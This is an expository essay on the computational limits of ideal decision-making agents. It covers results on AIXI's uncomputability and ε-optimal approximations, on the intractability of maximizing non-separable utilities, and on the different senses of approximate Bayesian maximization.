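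*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) argues that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible" and names its uncomputability as the major drawback. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) derives Solomonoff induction from requirements on an agent's behavior, such as rationality and consistency over time, and extends the derivation to AIXI. AIXI is also the upper bound of the Legg-Hutter score, a formal intelligence scale that averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight. The survey *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses AIXI as the scale's upper bound, though it calls the uncomputability of both AIXI and the scale the "big crux".

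Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, challenges the description of AIXI as "unbiased" by showing that its behavior depends heavily on the universal computer that defines its prior. If the agent has a fixed lifetime, some universal computers make every policy optimal, including one that does nothing. A predictor recovers from a bad choice of computer because the data correct it whatever it predicts, but an agent sees only the results of its own actions. If its prior discourages it from trying something, it may never find out that the prior was wrong. Leike concludes that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of prior, and reports that nobody has found a satisfactory criterion for a "natural" universal computer. An exact maximizer under a universal prior can therefore still serve its principal badly.

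### No version of AIXI is computable

The sequence that defies its predictor has a counterpart for agents. In Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, it takes the form of an environment that simulates the agent and rewards it only for doing something unexpected. The proof begins by assuming that some computable policy π is optimal under ξ:

1. Build an environment μ that runs π alongside the agent. It pays 0 as long as the agent does what π would do. Once the agent deviates, it pays 1 at every step from then on.
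2. Because π is computable, so is μ. The mixture ξ therefore gives μ some positive weight w.
3. Let the agent follow π in μ. It receives 0 forever. By an earlier theorem of Hutter's, a Bayesian agent of this kind learns to predict the rewards of its own policy, so the value it expects from following π shrinks toward 0 and eventually falls below w.
4. Deviating is always worth at least w. The environment μ agrees with everything the agent has seen, so its weight has not fallen, and in μ a deviation earns the highest possible reward from then on.
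5. At some point deviating is therefore better than following π, so π is not optimal after all.

Values here are divided by the sum of the remaining discount factors, so a reward of 1 forever has a value of 1. If μ takes 1,000 bits to specify, w is 2^(−1000). This incentive is tiny, but an agent should still act on it if it expects even less from its current policy.

This proof works for every universal computer. It needs no hidden states or difficult search, since μ is a simple world with two possible rewards. The contradiction arises because the agent is computable and its prior covers all computable worlds, including some that contain a copy of the agent. AIXI itself avoids this contradiction. A world that simulated AIXI would not be lower semicomputable, so AIXI's prior gives that world no weight. As a result, AIXI cannot consider the possibility that its world contains another AIXI.

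The theorem shows that no single program can return an optimal policy for every lifetime it is given as input. For any one fixed lifetime, an optimal program does exist. The best policy for 100 steps, for example, is a finite table, and some program contains that table, even if nobody can tell which program it is.

### How far AIXI is from computable

Leike and Hutter then located AIXI in the arithmetical hierarchy, using two definitions of a policy's value. The recursive definition, which is the formula above, counts every reward the agent receives. The iterative definition, which Hutter originally used for agents without a deadline, counts only rewards in histories that never end. An agent is ε-optimal if its policy's value is within ε of the best possible value after every history.

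| | Proved to be no harder than | Proved to be at least |
|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff's prior M | Σ₁ | Uncomputable |
| Conditional form of M | Δ₂ | Neither Σ₁ nor Π₁ |
| Exact AIXI, recursive value | Δ₃ | Uncomputable; Σ₁-hard for some universal computers |
| ε-optimal AIXI, recursive value | Δ₂ | Σ₁-hard for some universal computers |
| Exact AIXI, iterative value | Δ₄ | Uncomputable; Π₂-hard for some universal computers |
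| ε-optimal AIXI, iterative value | Δ₃ | Π₂-hard for some universal computers |

The entries for AIXI assume an infinite horizon with discounting. "Σ₁-hard" means that anyone with access to the agent's choices could solve the halting problem, and "Π₂-hard" means that they could also determine whether a program prints infinitely many symbols.

If the agent already knows its environment, and the environment is computable and never ends, an exactly optimal policy is limit computable and an ε-optimal one is computable, much as in discounted planning with hidden states. Most of AIXI's extra difficulty therefore comes from learning, because the agent's beliefs are only limit computable.

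Leike and Hutter state in their abstract, without qualification, that AIXI is not limit computable. The table supports this for the iterative definition with some universal computers. For exact AIXI under the recursive definition, there is a gap between the two columns. Σ₁-hardness is compatible with limit computability, and the matching Π₂ result concerns an agent in one specially built environment rather than AIXI itself. In the later journal version, *On the computability of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, they accordingly claim matching lower bounds only "in most cases".

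### Detecting a tie

An exact maximizer has to compare the values of its actions. As in discounted planning, a program with only estimates of those values can't distinguish an exact tie from a difference too small to detect yet. If apples and oranges are tied, apples may look better at 0.5001 to 0.4999, then oranges, then apples again, by ever smaller amounts. Either fruit would be fine, but the program keeps switching between them and never converges on a policy. Exact optimality is one level above the value function in Leike and Hutter's bounds because it requires distinguishing ties from tiny differences.

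The construction starts with any program and an agent that is unsure which of infinitely many worlds it is in, with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Action β gives a reward of 1 at every step in every world. Action α gives the same reward in world i if the program eventually prints an i-th symbol, and gives none otherwise. If the program prints infinitely many symbols, the two actions are exactly tied. If it stops after 39 symbols, α gives no reward in world 40 and every later one, so its expected reward per step is lower by 2^(−39), or about two parts in a trillion. An optimal agent that prefers α in a tie will therefore choose α exactly when the program prints infinitely many symbols, and no program can settle that question by guessing.

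This proof depends on the rule for ties, since an agent that always chose β would be optimal in all these problems without calculating anything. But letting the agent break ties freely doesn't help in general. If the payoffs of both actions depend on questions of this kind, any limit-computable policy can be made to choose the strictly worse action somewhere, as in the two-world argument for planning without a deadline. Ignoring small differences does help, because the loss from a wrong choice can be as small as it is here.

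### Histories that end

The second source of extra difficulty is the missing probability in the mixture ξ. Some programs in it produce percepts for a while and then nothing more, as if the world had ended. AIXI can't simply leave them out, because no algorithm can determine which programs go on forever. Given this, the two definitions of value are, before dividing by the discounts:

$$\text{recursive:}\quad \sum_{m=1}^{\infty}\sum_{h_{1:m}}\gamma_m r_m\,\xi^{\pi}(h_{1:m})$$

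$$\text{iterative:}\quad \lim_{m\to\infty}\sum_{h_{1:m}}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{m}\gamma_k r_k\Big)\,\xi^{\pi}(h_{1:m})$$

The recursive definition weights each reward by the probability that the history reaches that reward. The iterative definition adds up rewards only from histories that are still going at step m, then lets m grow without limit, so a history that ends contributes nothing, however much reward the agent received before then.

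In an example from Leike and Hutter, action α gives a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while β gives a reward of 0.01 and the world continues forever without further rewards. The recursive definition makes α worth 100 times as much as β, but the iterative definition makes α worth nothing, so an agent that follows it chooses β. The agent behaves as if it were certain to survive and gives up 99 percent of the reward it could have had. It is therefore not maximizing expected reward under its own beliefs.

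The same feature makes the iterative value harder to compute. As m increases, the iterative sum can rise with new rewards and fall as histories drop out, and whether a history drops out depends on whether some program keeps printing forever, which is a Π₂ question. If rewards are never negative, the recursive sum can only grow as m increases, so a program can approach it from below. A program can also approach the probability of the history so far from below, and dividing the sum by this probability gives a limit-computable value. Changing to the recursive definition therefore removes the difficulty and also corrects the agent's goal.

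Counting every reward still requires a view about what a missing percept means. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) explain that the recursive definition in effect treats a missing percept as death, with no reward afterwards. They propose an alternative in which it represents total ignorance, meaning that a hypothesis has stopped making predictions and anything might happen next. They then assume the worst outcome that remains possible.

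The choice can reverse the agent's preferences. In one of their examples, a safe action pays 1 at each step. A risky action pays 2, but each time there is a probability of 1/2 that the percepts stop before the payment. With discounts of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always playing safe is worth 1. If the gap means death, always taking the risk is worth

$$2\left(\tfrac14+\tfrac1{16}+\tfrac1{64}+\cdots\right)=\tfrac23$$

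so the agent should play safe. If the gap means ignorance, and the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, the worst that can follow is a reward of 1 at every step. This adds another 2/3 and raises the total to 4/3, so the agent should take the risk. When 0 is among the possible rewards and none are negative, the two readings give the same value.

Wyeth and Hutter also let AIXI maximize any continuous utility function over histories instead of a sum of rewards, which brings it closer to an agent that serves a principal. Continuity means, roughly, that events in the very distant future make little difference to utility. Without it there may be no best policy, as with the robot that always does better by waiting one more step for mail. On the ignorance reading, and for suitable nonnegative utilities, the best value at the start is lower semicomputable, which is a stronger property than limit computable.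 But they point out that this doesn't directly improve the result for ε-optimal agents, because limit-computable values were already enough for their limit-computable approximation.

### Good guesses with no stopping time

Under the recursive definition, an ε-optimal version of AIXI is limit computable. Leike and Hutter prove this by rounding values to a grid, but a simpler rule conveys the idea. For each history, the program keeps an estimate of every action's value and changes its choice only when another action's estimate is higher by more than a fixed margin, say 0.01. As the estimates converge, they eventually fluctuate by less than the margin, and the choice stops changing. The final action is at most 0.01 worse than the best. The margin has to shrink with each action the agent takes, for example by half, because otherwise small losses would add up over many actions.

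The margin can even shrink to zero over the agent's lifetime at any computable rate, so the agent's value approaches the optimum. The agent therefore loses almost no reward by giving up exact maximization.

The agent has no way to know when to act. It may favor apples after an hour of computing and still favor them after a year, then switch to oranges because a short program has finally printed something. If the agent could compute an upper bound on how long its choice takes to settle, it could wait that long and then act, and its policy would be computable. But Leike and Hutter prove that for some universal computers no ε-optimal policy is computable, even with ε as large as 1/9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

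The construction starts with an ordinary universal mixture ξ and a special environment ν. The environment ν behaves like ξ until the agent has observed n − 1 ones followed by a zero. From then on, action α gives a reward of 1/2 at every step. Action β gives a reward of 1 at every step if the n-th program halts; otherwise, the environment ends at some point and β has no value. A new mixture gives ν a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of 1/8, and it is still universal because it contains everything that ξ does.

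- If the program halts, β is better than α by 1/2 within ν, which contributes 1/4 after weighting. Whatever ξ predicts can offset this by at most 1/8, so β is better by at least 1/8.
- If the program never halts, α is better by at least 1/8 for the same reason.

A policy within 1/9 of the best must therefore choose β exactly when the program halts, and no computable policy can do this for every n. After some history, the agent's choice will be worse than the best one by an eighth of the whole scale. This is true however much thinking time a designer allows, even if the time grows with the length of the history by any computable formula.

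This result is limited in two ways. First, the proof uses a specially built universal computer and doesn't show that a more natural one would have the same effect. Second, ε-optimality requires a good choice after every history, as Liu's strictest guarantee for signals does. If a discounting agent were judged only by its expected value at the start, it could come within 1/9 of the best possible value with a finite table of actions, because rewards far in the future hardly count. Some program contains the right table, but that doesn't give us a way to find it.

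### An optimal agent that can predict itself

One later result, on agents that have to predict one another, does make exact optimality limit computable. For two Bayesian players to learn each other's strategies, each has to give the other's strategy positive probability, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth. AIXI does not meet this condition, because its prior covers only computable and lower semicomputable worlds, and a world that contains AIXI is neither.

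In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues solve the problem with a reflective oracle, which answers questions about what programs will do, even when those programs can consult the oracle themselves. With an ordinary oracle, a program could query what it is about to do and then do the opposite. A reflective oracle avoids this contradiction because it may answer at random in borderline cases, with probabilities that make its answers consistent with what the programs then do. The resulting class of strategies contains every computable strategy and the Bayes-optimal strategies for any reasonable prior over the class.

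Some reflective oracles are limit computable, and so are the strategies that use them, including strategies that are exactly optimal, not just within ε of optimal. Ties are no longer a problem because the oracle may give any answer when two actions are equally good, so the tie doesn't have to be detected. This result doesn't contradict Leike and Hutter's theorems, because the agent's prior covers a different class of worlds. It also doesn't provide a stopping time, since a program can only approach the oracle's answers through guesses that it may later revise.

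### Does an ideal agent have to be limit computable?

Leike and Hutter hold that any model of a perfect agent must be limit computable, because one that no ordinary computer can approximate would be useless for guiding practical research. The original infinite-horizon AIXI fails this standard for at least some universal computers, but ε-optimal AIXI with the recursive value meets it.

Limit computability guarantees very little in practice. The method that guesses "runs forever" until a program stops is also limit computable, but if the program stops after 10¹⁰⁰ steps, the guess will be wrong for as long as anyone could consult it. A designer who wants to know what an agent should do by tomorrow gets no more help from an estimate that is eventually right than from one that never converges. Limit computability also does not require a sensible prior, so a limit-computable agent can have one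 of Leike's bad priors and do nothing.

Failing probably doesn't make an ideal useless, either. Leike and Hutter mention that AIXI had already inspired some impressive applications, even though its standard infinite-horizon definition at the time was the iterative one. Those applications didn't depend on guesses about all programs converging. *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) presents AIXI as part of a theory of what it means to act intelligently in an unknown environment. To approximate AIXI on real machines, Hutter and colleagues use context tree weighting, an efficient form of Bayesian updating, and estimate the value of plans by sampling possible futures. These methods keep AIXI's combination of a Bayesian mixture and planning but replace the parts that no computer can handle.

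Limit computability is more convincing as a test of whether computation can approach what a definition requires at all. The iterative value fails this test for some universal computers, even with a margin of ε, and it is also the wrong formula for expected reward. But a standard for trying has to apply to agents that act at a particular time, with whatever they have computed by then, and a limit-computable ideal doesn't specify how good their guesses should be at that point.

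## Utility over outcomes with many parts

In the results so far, the utility function has added little difficulty. It is a small fixed table in Liu's theorems about evidence and a sum of rewards in AIXI. But a principal may care about hundreds of things, and the value of one may depend on the others. Finding the best option can then be intractable even for an agent that knows all the probabilities and makes only one choice.

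An example with two kinds of fruit shows the problem. An agent orders apples and oranges, choosing one of two shops, North or South, for each kind. A delivery van will serve only one of the shops today, each with probability 1/2, and orders from the other won't arrive. One principal can eat everything, so utility is the number of fruits that arrive. Another can eat only one fruit before the rest spoil, so a second fruit adds no utility.

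| Orders | Expected utility if every fruit counts | Expected utility if only one counts |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the same shop | 1 | 1/2 |
| One from each shop | 1 | 1 |

The first utility is additively separable, which means that it is a sum with one term for each part of the outcome:

$$u(x_1,\dots,x_n)=u_1(x_1)+\dots+u_n(x_n)$$

An agent serving the first principal can decide about apples and then about oranges without comparing combinations, which economists call choice bracketing. This method fails the second principal. If the van serves North with probability 0.51, an agent that brackets its choices orders both fruits from North, and the principal gets no fruit 49 percent of the time. Ordering one fruit from each shop would guarantee that one arrives.

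### Which utilities allow fast maximization

Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, asks which utility functions a fast algorithm could maximize exactly. An outcome in the model is a list of n numbers, one for each part. A lottery assigns such a list to every possible scenario, so the parts can be correlated. The most important menus are product menus, which offer a few options for each part and let the agent combine them freely. With 100 parts and two options for each, the agent reads only 200 options but must choose among 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, combinations.

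Camara places two requirements on a choice rule, which specifies what the agent picks from every menu:

- The rule is *rational* if there is some continuous utility function whose expected value it maximizes on every menu. By a 1944 theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, this is the same as having preferences that obey a short list of axioms, such as transitivity.
- The rule is *tractable* if a polynomial-time algorithm can carry it out.

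The utility function in the first requirement only has to fit the choices, and need not be what the agent or its principal cares about. The second requirement restricts the whole rule but doesn't rule out any single choice, since an algorithm can memorize the right answers for a finite number of menus. Camara also excludes trick descriptions, such as an offer of shares in a company whose profits depend on whether some traveling salesman problem has a short tour. In product menus, the scenarios and amounts are all written out plainly.

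The main theorem concerns symmetric rules, which treat all parts of an outcome alike, as when each part is the income from a different investment. If P ≠ NP, every symmetric rule that is both rational and tractable maximizes an additively separable utility, so its choices are the same as those of an agent that decides each part separately. Conversely, an agent can quickly maximize any separable utility on product menus if it can quickly calculate the utility of a given outcome.

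The theorem applies even to some ordinary preferences. If a principal cares only about total income, utility has the form f(x₁ + x₂ + …), which is separable only if f is a straight line. So unless the principal is indifferent to risk, no tractable agent can exactly maximize the principal's expected utility on every menu. The proof uses correlated lotteries, so it doesn't cover an investor whose options are all independent.

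### A formula as a shopping list

The proof uses MAX 2-SAT. In this problem, each clause of a formula joins two variables, or their negations, with "or", and the task is to find the assignment of truth values that makes the most clauses true. Checking whether *all* the clauses can be true is easy, but finding the largest number that can be true at once is NP-hard.

The formula from the earlier planning example, without its quantifiers, has clauses of this kind:

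$$(x \lor y) \land (\lnot y \lor z) \land (y \lor \lnot z)$$

The formula becomes a menu if each clause is one of three equally likely scenarios and each variable is a kind of fruit. Every fruit has two suppliers, "true" and "false". A supplier delivers in a scenario exactly when giving the variable that supplier's value makes the scenario's clause true.

| Fruit | The "true" supplier delivers in | The "false" supplier delivers in |
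|---|---|---|
| Apples (x) | Scenario 1 | No scenario |
| Bananas (y) | Scenarios 1 and 3 | Scenario 2 |
| Oranges (z) | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |

For a principal who needs just one fruit, the expected utility of an order is the share of clauses that the matching assignment makes true. Ordering everything from the "true" suppliers guarantees a fruit. An agent that brackets would get apples and bananas right, but the two orange suppliers would look equally good to it, since each delivers in one scenario out of three. If it picks the "false" one, nothing arrives in scenario 2 and expected utility falls to 2/3. If a tractable agent always found the best order, it would solve MAX 2-SAT for every formula, so P would equal NP.

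That settles one utility function. The theorem covers every symmetric utility that isn't separable, and for each of them there are amounts a and b, with the other parts held fixed, such that

$$u(a,a,\dots)+u(b,b,\dots)\ \ne\ u(a,b,\dots)+u(b,a,\dots)$$

If the amounts are 0 and 1 and the principal needs one fruit, the left side is 1 and the right side is 2. Camara uses this inequality to build the menu, which encodes either MAX 2-SAT or the equally hard problem of making the fewest clauses true, depending on which side is larger.

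The construction needs adjusting when goods are worth more together. If utility is (x₁ + x₂ + …)², the menu above would give a utility of 4 when both halves of a clause are true and only 1 when one is, although the clause counts once either way. Camara therefore gives each clause three scenarios, one for each way of making it true, and reduces the payments in the first to about 0.82. The three utilities then sum to 14/3 if either or both halves are true and to 2 if neither is, so the best order again makes the most clauses true.

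### When only some parts interact

Most principals' preferences aren't symmetric, and some interactions between choices don't make maximization intractable. Camara gives the example of someone who must choose a city and decide whether to buy snow boots, a swimsuit, gasoline and so on. The value of each purchase depends on the city but not on the other purchases. An agent can therefore work out the best purchases for each city and then choose the city. With five cities and 100 products, each with two options, that takes 1,000 small evaluations instead of a search through more than 10³⁰ plans. Camara calls this kind of procedure dynamic choice bracketing.

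We can generalize the example with a network that has a point for each part. Two points are linked unless utility is a sum of two terms, one that leaves out the first part and one that leaves out the second. The network's Hadwiger number is the largest number of points, all linked to one another, that can be left after deleting points and merging linked ones. It is 2 for the city example, however many products there are. For a symmetric utility that isn't separable, every part interacts with every other, so the Hadwiger number equals the number of parts.

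Camara proves that if a rule is rational and tractable, the Hadwiger number of its utility can grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of parts. The proof assumes a stronger form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so the proof fails if the announced 3-SAT algorithms are correct. The theorem for symmetric rules assumes only P ≠ NP.

Camara's converse, that an agent can tractably maximize any utility whose Hadwiger number grows this slowly, appears to be false. If the parts form a large square grid and each interacts only with its neighbors, the condition holds, because any network that can be drawn without crossing lines has a Hadwiger number of at most 4. But Francisco Barahona proved in 1982 that finding the lowest-energy state of a flat lattice of magnets in a magnetic field is NP-hard, and a product menu can encode that problem. Low treewidth, which makes exact inference tractable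 in belief networks, is a safer condition. Slow growth of the Hadwiger number is still necessary for tractability, and the argument about serving a principal well depends only on that.

### Serving well without maximizing anything

If exactly maximizing the principal's utility is intractable, the agent could still be rational in Camara's sense by exactly maximizing a different utility that is easier to maximize. Camara shows that this can serve the principal very badly.

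Let the principal's utility be the square root of the total amount of 100 goods. There are 102 equally likely scenarios, and the agent chooses a supplier for each good. A general supplier carries all the goods and delivers everything ordered from it in two of the scenarios and nothing in the others. Each good also has a specialist supplier that delivers one unit in a single scenario, a different one for each good. An agent that chooses each good's supplier separately always picks the general supplier, because it is twice as likely to deliver. The principal then gets all 100 goods in two scenarios and nothing in the other 100, so expected utility is 2/102 × √100, or about 0.20.

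A greedy agent does much better. It goes through the goods in order and picks the supplier for each that adds the most expected utility to the choices already made, as if no later goods would arrive. It orders the first good from the general supplier and the other 99 from specialists, which gives the best possible expected utility, 101/102, or about 0.99. With 10,000 goods, deciding on each good separately would yield only about 2 percent of the optimum.

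The same trap catches every rule that is both rational and tractable. Because the Hadwiger number of such a rule's utility grows slowly, its network has few links, and one can find a large group of parts with no links between them. Within that group the agent ignores how the parts combine, so one can build the menu there. Camara's theorem says that no such rule can guarantee the principal any fixed fraction of the best expected utility, however small, as the number of parts grows. The theorem holds when the principal's utility

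- treats all parts alike,
- always rises when any part increases, and
- grows more slowly than the number of parts, so that n full parts together are worth at most about n^(1−δ) for some δ > 0.

If the utility is also easy to calculate and has diminishing returns, the greedy agent gets at least half of the best expected utility on every product menu. The square root of the total meets all these conditions.

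The theorem assumes that some problems in NP have no polynomial-time algorithm, even with a short piece of advice prepared in advance for each input length. This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP, but the announced 3-SAT algorithms wouldn't refute it. The impossibility result also applies to agents that receive such advice, so training an agent for a long time beforehand doesn't avoid it.

The greedy agent's choices don't fit any continuous utility function, because no gain in a later good, however large, can make up for even a tiny loss in an earlier one. Another method runs a separable rule and the greedy one on the same menu and keeps whichever result is better for the principal. It never does worse than the separable rule and always achieves at least half the optimum. But an agent that uses it may choose A over B from one menu and B over A from another, which a consistent maximizer would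 do only if the two were tied.

A principal whose goods interact may therefore be better off with an agent whose choices don't maximize any continuous utility over outcomes. Someone who tried to infer that agent's goal by looking for such a utility would find none. But an agent with perfectly consistent choices could badly neglect the principal's interests. If utility could also depend on the menu the agent faced, some utility would fit any behavior, and we would learn nothing from the fit.

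One could object that these results concern only the worst case. In *Tractable Choice*, Camara responds with the example of an algorithm that takes a minute on 99 percent of inputs and a year on the rest. An agent in a hurry could stop the algorithm after a minute and pick an inferior option if it has no answer yet. This seems sensible, and it is tractable because the agent always decides in time, but it isn't rational by the axioms, which require the best choice every time. Camara concludes that people who object to worst-case analysis should change the definition of rationality, not the definition of tractability.

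### Budgets and Savage's axioms

Separable utility helps only if the agent can choose each part freely, which a shared budget prevents. *Uncertainty and computational complexity* (Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski, 2018) illustrates this with the knapsack problem, which is to pack the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. The items' values add up, but the problem is still NP-hard. One example in the paper has ten items and a weight limit of 265. Taking items in order of value per unit of weight, until the next one doesn't fit, gives a total value of 322. The best set has three items and is worth 375.

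People find such problems hard too. In an experiment with 10 to 12 items, about 77 percent of participants found the best set when the simple ordering method would have found it. On the hardest instances, where an algorithm has to try sets of four items before the ordering method can correctly fill the remaining space, about 7 percent succeeded.

Bossaerts and colleagues direct their argument at Leonard Savage's version of expected-utility theory, which derives both an agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences. Savage's first axiom requires the agent to rank every pair of available acts, with ties allowed. Ten goods form 1,024 bundles, and comparing every pair of bundles takes 523,776 comparisons. Bossaerts and colleagues put the number at over 102 million, but that is the number of ways to rank ten items with ties. An agent that can calculate each bundle's value also doesn't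 need to compare every pair. The hardness of the knapsack problem is a better argument, because it applies to every method of finding the top bundle.

They also point out that many problems are hard even to approximate. The knapsack problem is an exception, since known algorithms can get within any fixed percentage of the best value in polynomial time.

The "as if" defense of expected-utility theory fails for AI agents because the theorems limit what an agent chooses, whatever method it uses. Economists often offer this defense for people, saying that they choose *as if* they were maximizing, however they actually decide. Bossaerts and colleagues reply that someone whose choices always match the solutions to an intractable problem has solved it, which contradicts its being intractable. Camara similarly argues that we could translate hard formulas into menus and read the answers off the person's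 choices.

### What a record of choices can show

This reply works only against a claim about what someone would choose from every menu, and real observers have only a finite record of choices. For a consumer who buys goods within a budget, maximizing utility is hard in the worst case. But Echenique, Golovin and Wierman (2010) prove in *A Revealed Preference Approach to Computational Complexity in Economics* that if a record of purchases fits any utility-maximizing consumer, it also fits one whose utility a fast algorithm can maximize. The record doesn't determine the consumer's utility for budgets that never came up, so one can always fill the gaps in a way that makes the utility easy to maximize. Purchases consistent with utility maximization therefore never prove that a consumer solved a hard problem.

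This result is compatible with Camara's theorem, which concerns choices among lotteries from every possible menu. It is also little help to an agent that acts for a principal. Echenique and colleagues can pick any easy utility that fits the recorded choices, but the agent has to serve its principal's actual utility, including on menus it has never faced.

Whether a utility function can be computed from an agent's preferences is a separate question. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a suitable function exists if the preferences obey their axioms, but when there are infinitely many outcomes, their theorem doesn't provide a program that computes it. Lopez-Wild's *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem* supplies one under the extra condition that, for any simple lottery, programs can list the lotteries the agent ranks strictly above it and those the agent ranks strictly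 below it.

For example, if an apple has a utility of 1 and getting nothing has a utility of 0, the utility of an orange is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between an orange for certain and an apple with probability p. A program may never be able to confirm exact indifference, for the same reason that it can't detect a tie, but it only needs strict preferences. If the agent prefers the orange to a 59 percent chance of an apple, but prefers a 61 percent chance of an apple to the orange, the orange's utility lies between 0.59 and 0.61. Further comparisons can narrow this range to any desired width.

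Lopez-Wild proves a converse only for outcome spaces that satisfy a technical condition called computable compactness, and leaves open whether Savage's theorem has a computable version. Lopez-Wild's theorem also does not bound how long the calculation takes. Camara proves a counterpart with a time bound. If an agent's choice rule is rational and tractable, its utility can be computed from pairwise comparisons of lotteries, to within any error ε, in time polynomial in the number of parts and 1/ε.

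Maximizing a utility can be much harder than calculating it. For example, it is easy to check whether at least one fruit has arrived, but choosing suppliers to make that as likely as possible is NP-hard.

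## What it means to maximize approximately

The usual reply to these theorems is that a good agent only has to maximize approximately, but "approximately" has at least five meanings, and an agent can be close to the maximizer in one sense and far from it in another. A character named Bob gives a version of this reply in a fictional dialogue in *Against strong bayesianism*. He admits that no one with finite computing power can be exactly Bayesian, but thinks that most good reasoning approximates the Bayesian ideal. Some approximations are much easier than the exact calculation. In discounted planning, for example, an algorithm can always find a nearly best policy but not always the best one.

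### Five senses

Let V(π) be the expected utility of the agent's policy and V* the highest expected utility available. To call the agent an approximate maximizer could mean any of the following:

- Its value is within an additive margin of the best: V(π) ≥ V* − ε.
- Its value is within a factor of the best: V(π) ≥ cV*, for some c below 1.
- It succeeds with high probability: on every problem, a method that uses random bits meets its target with probability at least 1 − δ.
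- It usually chooses the same act as an exact maximizer, in at least a share 1 − δ of the situations it meets.
- It runs a similar process, for example by imagining a few possible outcomes instead of weighing them all.

Succeeding with high probability differs from usually choosing the ideal act because the failures have different causes. An agent that fails because of unlucky random bits can often run its method several more times and take a majority vote. An agent that can't read encrypted messages will fail on them every time, so its overall success rate depends on what share of its messages are encrypted.

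An agent that almost always chooses the ideal act can obtain far less value than one that never does. Suppose two office robots each handle 1,000 letters a year. Of these, 999 are ordinary letters, each worth 1 to the principal if delivered at once. The other is a court summons, worth 9,000 if it arrives. Robot A delivers every ordinary letter at once but throws away the summons. Robot B delivers everything an hour late, which reduces each letter's value by 1 percent.

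| | Letters handled in the best way | Share of the possible value |
|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 99.9% | about 10% |
| Robot B | 0% | 99% |

The principal is far better off with Robot B than with Robot A, even though Robot A almost always does what an exact maximizer would do and Robot B never does.

Kwisthout and van Rooij, in *Bridging the Gap between Theory and Practice of Approximate Bayesian Inference*, distinguish an answer that is nearly as good as the best answer from one that resembles it. A ten-digit code with nine correct digits resembles the right code but won't open the lock. Kwisthout also considers approximation by rank, which requires an answer among the best few, and argues that approximating the most probable explanation of some evidence is generally intractable under all of these notions.

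### Approximate explanations can be as hard as exact ones

In *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij argue that approximation by itself does not make intractable Bayesian calculations tractable. They are responding to cognitive scientists who model the mind as a Bayesian reasoner, and who often concede that the exact calculations are intractable but reply that the mind approximates them. Kwisthout and colleagues don't deny that the mind does this.

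Their example is the most probable explanation. Given some observations and a network of probabilities, the task is to label each hypothesis true or false so that the whole combination is as probable as possible. They cite proofs that it is NP-hard to find this combination, to find one with close to the highest probability, and to find one with a probability of at least q, for any q between 0 and 1.

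In the formula networks used to prove that inference is hard, finding an answer within some factor of the highest probability is no easier than finding the most probable answer. Suppose the agent observes that a formula is true and has to find the most probable values of its variables. Every assignment that makes the formula true has the same positive probability, and every other assignment has probability zero. An answer with even a trillionth of the highest probability must therefore make the formula true, which means it has the highest probability.

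Programs that approximate Bayesian reasoning nevertheless often run fast and give good answers. Kwisthout and colleagues' explanation is that the model covers every possible network, while the programs do well only on networks where the task is easy. They propose stating this restriction explicitly. If the network has low treewidth, for example, an algorithm can find the most probable explanation exactly and quickly.

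Sometimes an agent needs both a restriction and an approximation. In a harder version of the task, known as MAP, the agent explains only some of the hidden variables and averages over the others. Park and Darwiche (2011), in *Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations*, prove that MAP is NP-complete and can't be effectively approximated even on polytrees, which are networks with at most one path between any two variables. De Campos (2010), in *New Results for the MAP Problem in Bayesian Networks*, shows that MAP stays hard to solve exactly on very simple networks. But if treewidth and the number of values per variable are both limited, de Campos's algorithm can get within any chosen error ε of the best answer, in time polynomial in the size of the network and 1/ε. Many researchers had thought such a guarantee impossible.

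Methods without a guarantee can be useful too. Park and Darwiche report that their own best-effort algorithms gave accurate answers in many cases.

### The reply from sampling

Many Bayesian cognitive scientists think that people reason by imagining a few possibilities, sampled in proportion to their probability. Levy's *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?* discusses a model in which people judge whether a tower of bricks will fall by mentally simulating it "only one or a few" times, with some uncertainty about where the bricks are. The model's creators estimated that people's answers were consistent with three to seven simulations.

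A few samples can be enough to get close to the best expected utility. After the mail sensor reports mail, the robot assigns probability 0.82 to there being mail, and collecting has an expected utility of about 7.7. A robot that draws one sample and does what would be best in that case collects 82 percent of the time, so it gets 82 percent of the best expected utility. A robot that draws three samples and averages the utility of collecting over them stays put only if none of the three contains mail. It therefore collects 99.4 percent of the time and gets 99.4 percent of the best expected utility.

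Deciding from a few samples fails when rare outcomes matter most. Suppose opening a parcel is worth 1, but one parcel in a thousand destroys something worth 10,000. Opening a parcel then has an expected utility of about −9. A robot that draws seven samples will see no disaster 99.3 percent of the time, and will then open the parcel. It needs about 3,000 samples to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one disaster. It could deliberately sample disasters more often, but only if it knew which possibilities to look for.

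Each sample must also take little computation. If an algorithm could quickly draw samples that fit the evidence on every belief network, it could also quickly estimate conditional probabilities, and Dagum and Luby's theorem makes such an algorithm very unlikely. Sampling methods often guarantee the correct distribution only as computing time grows without bound.

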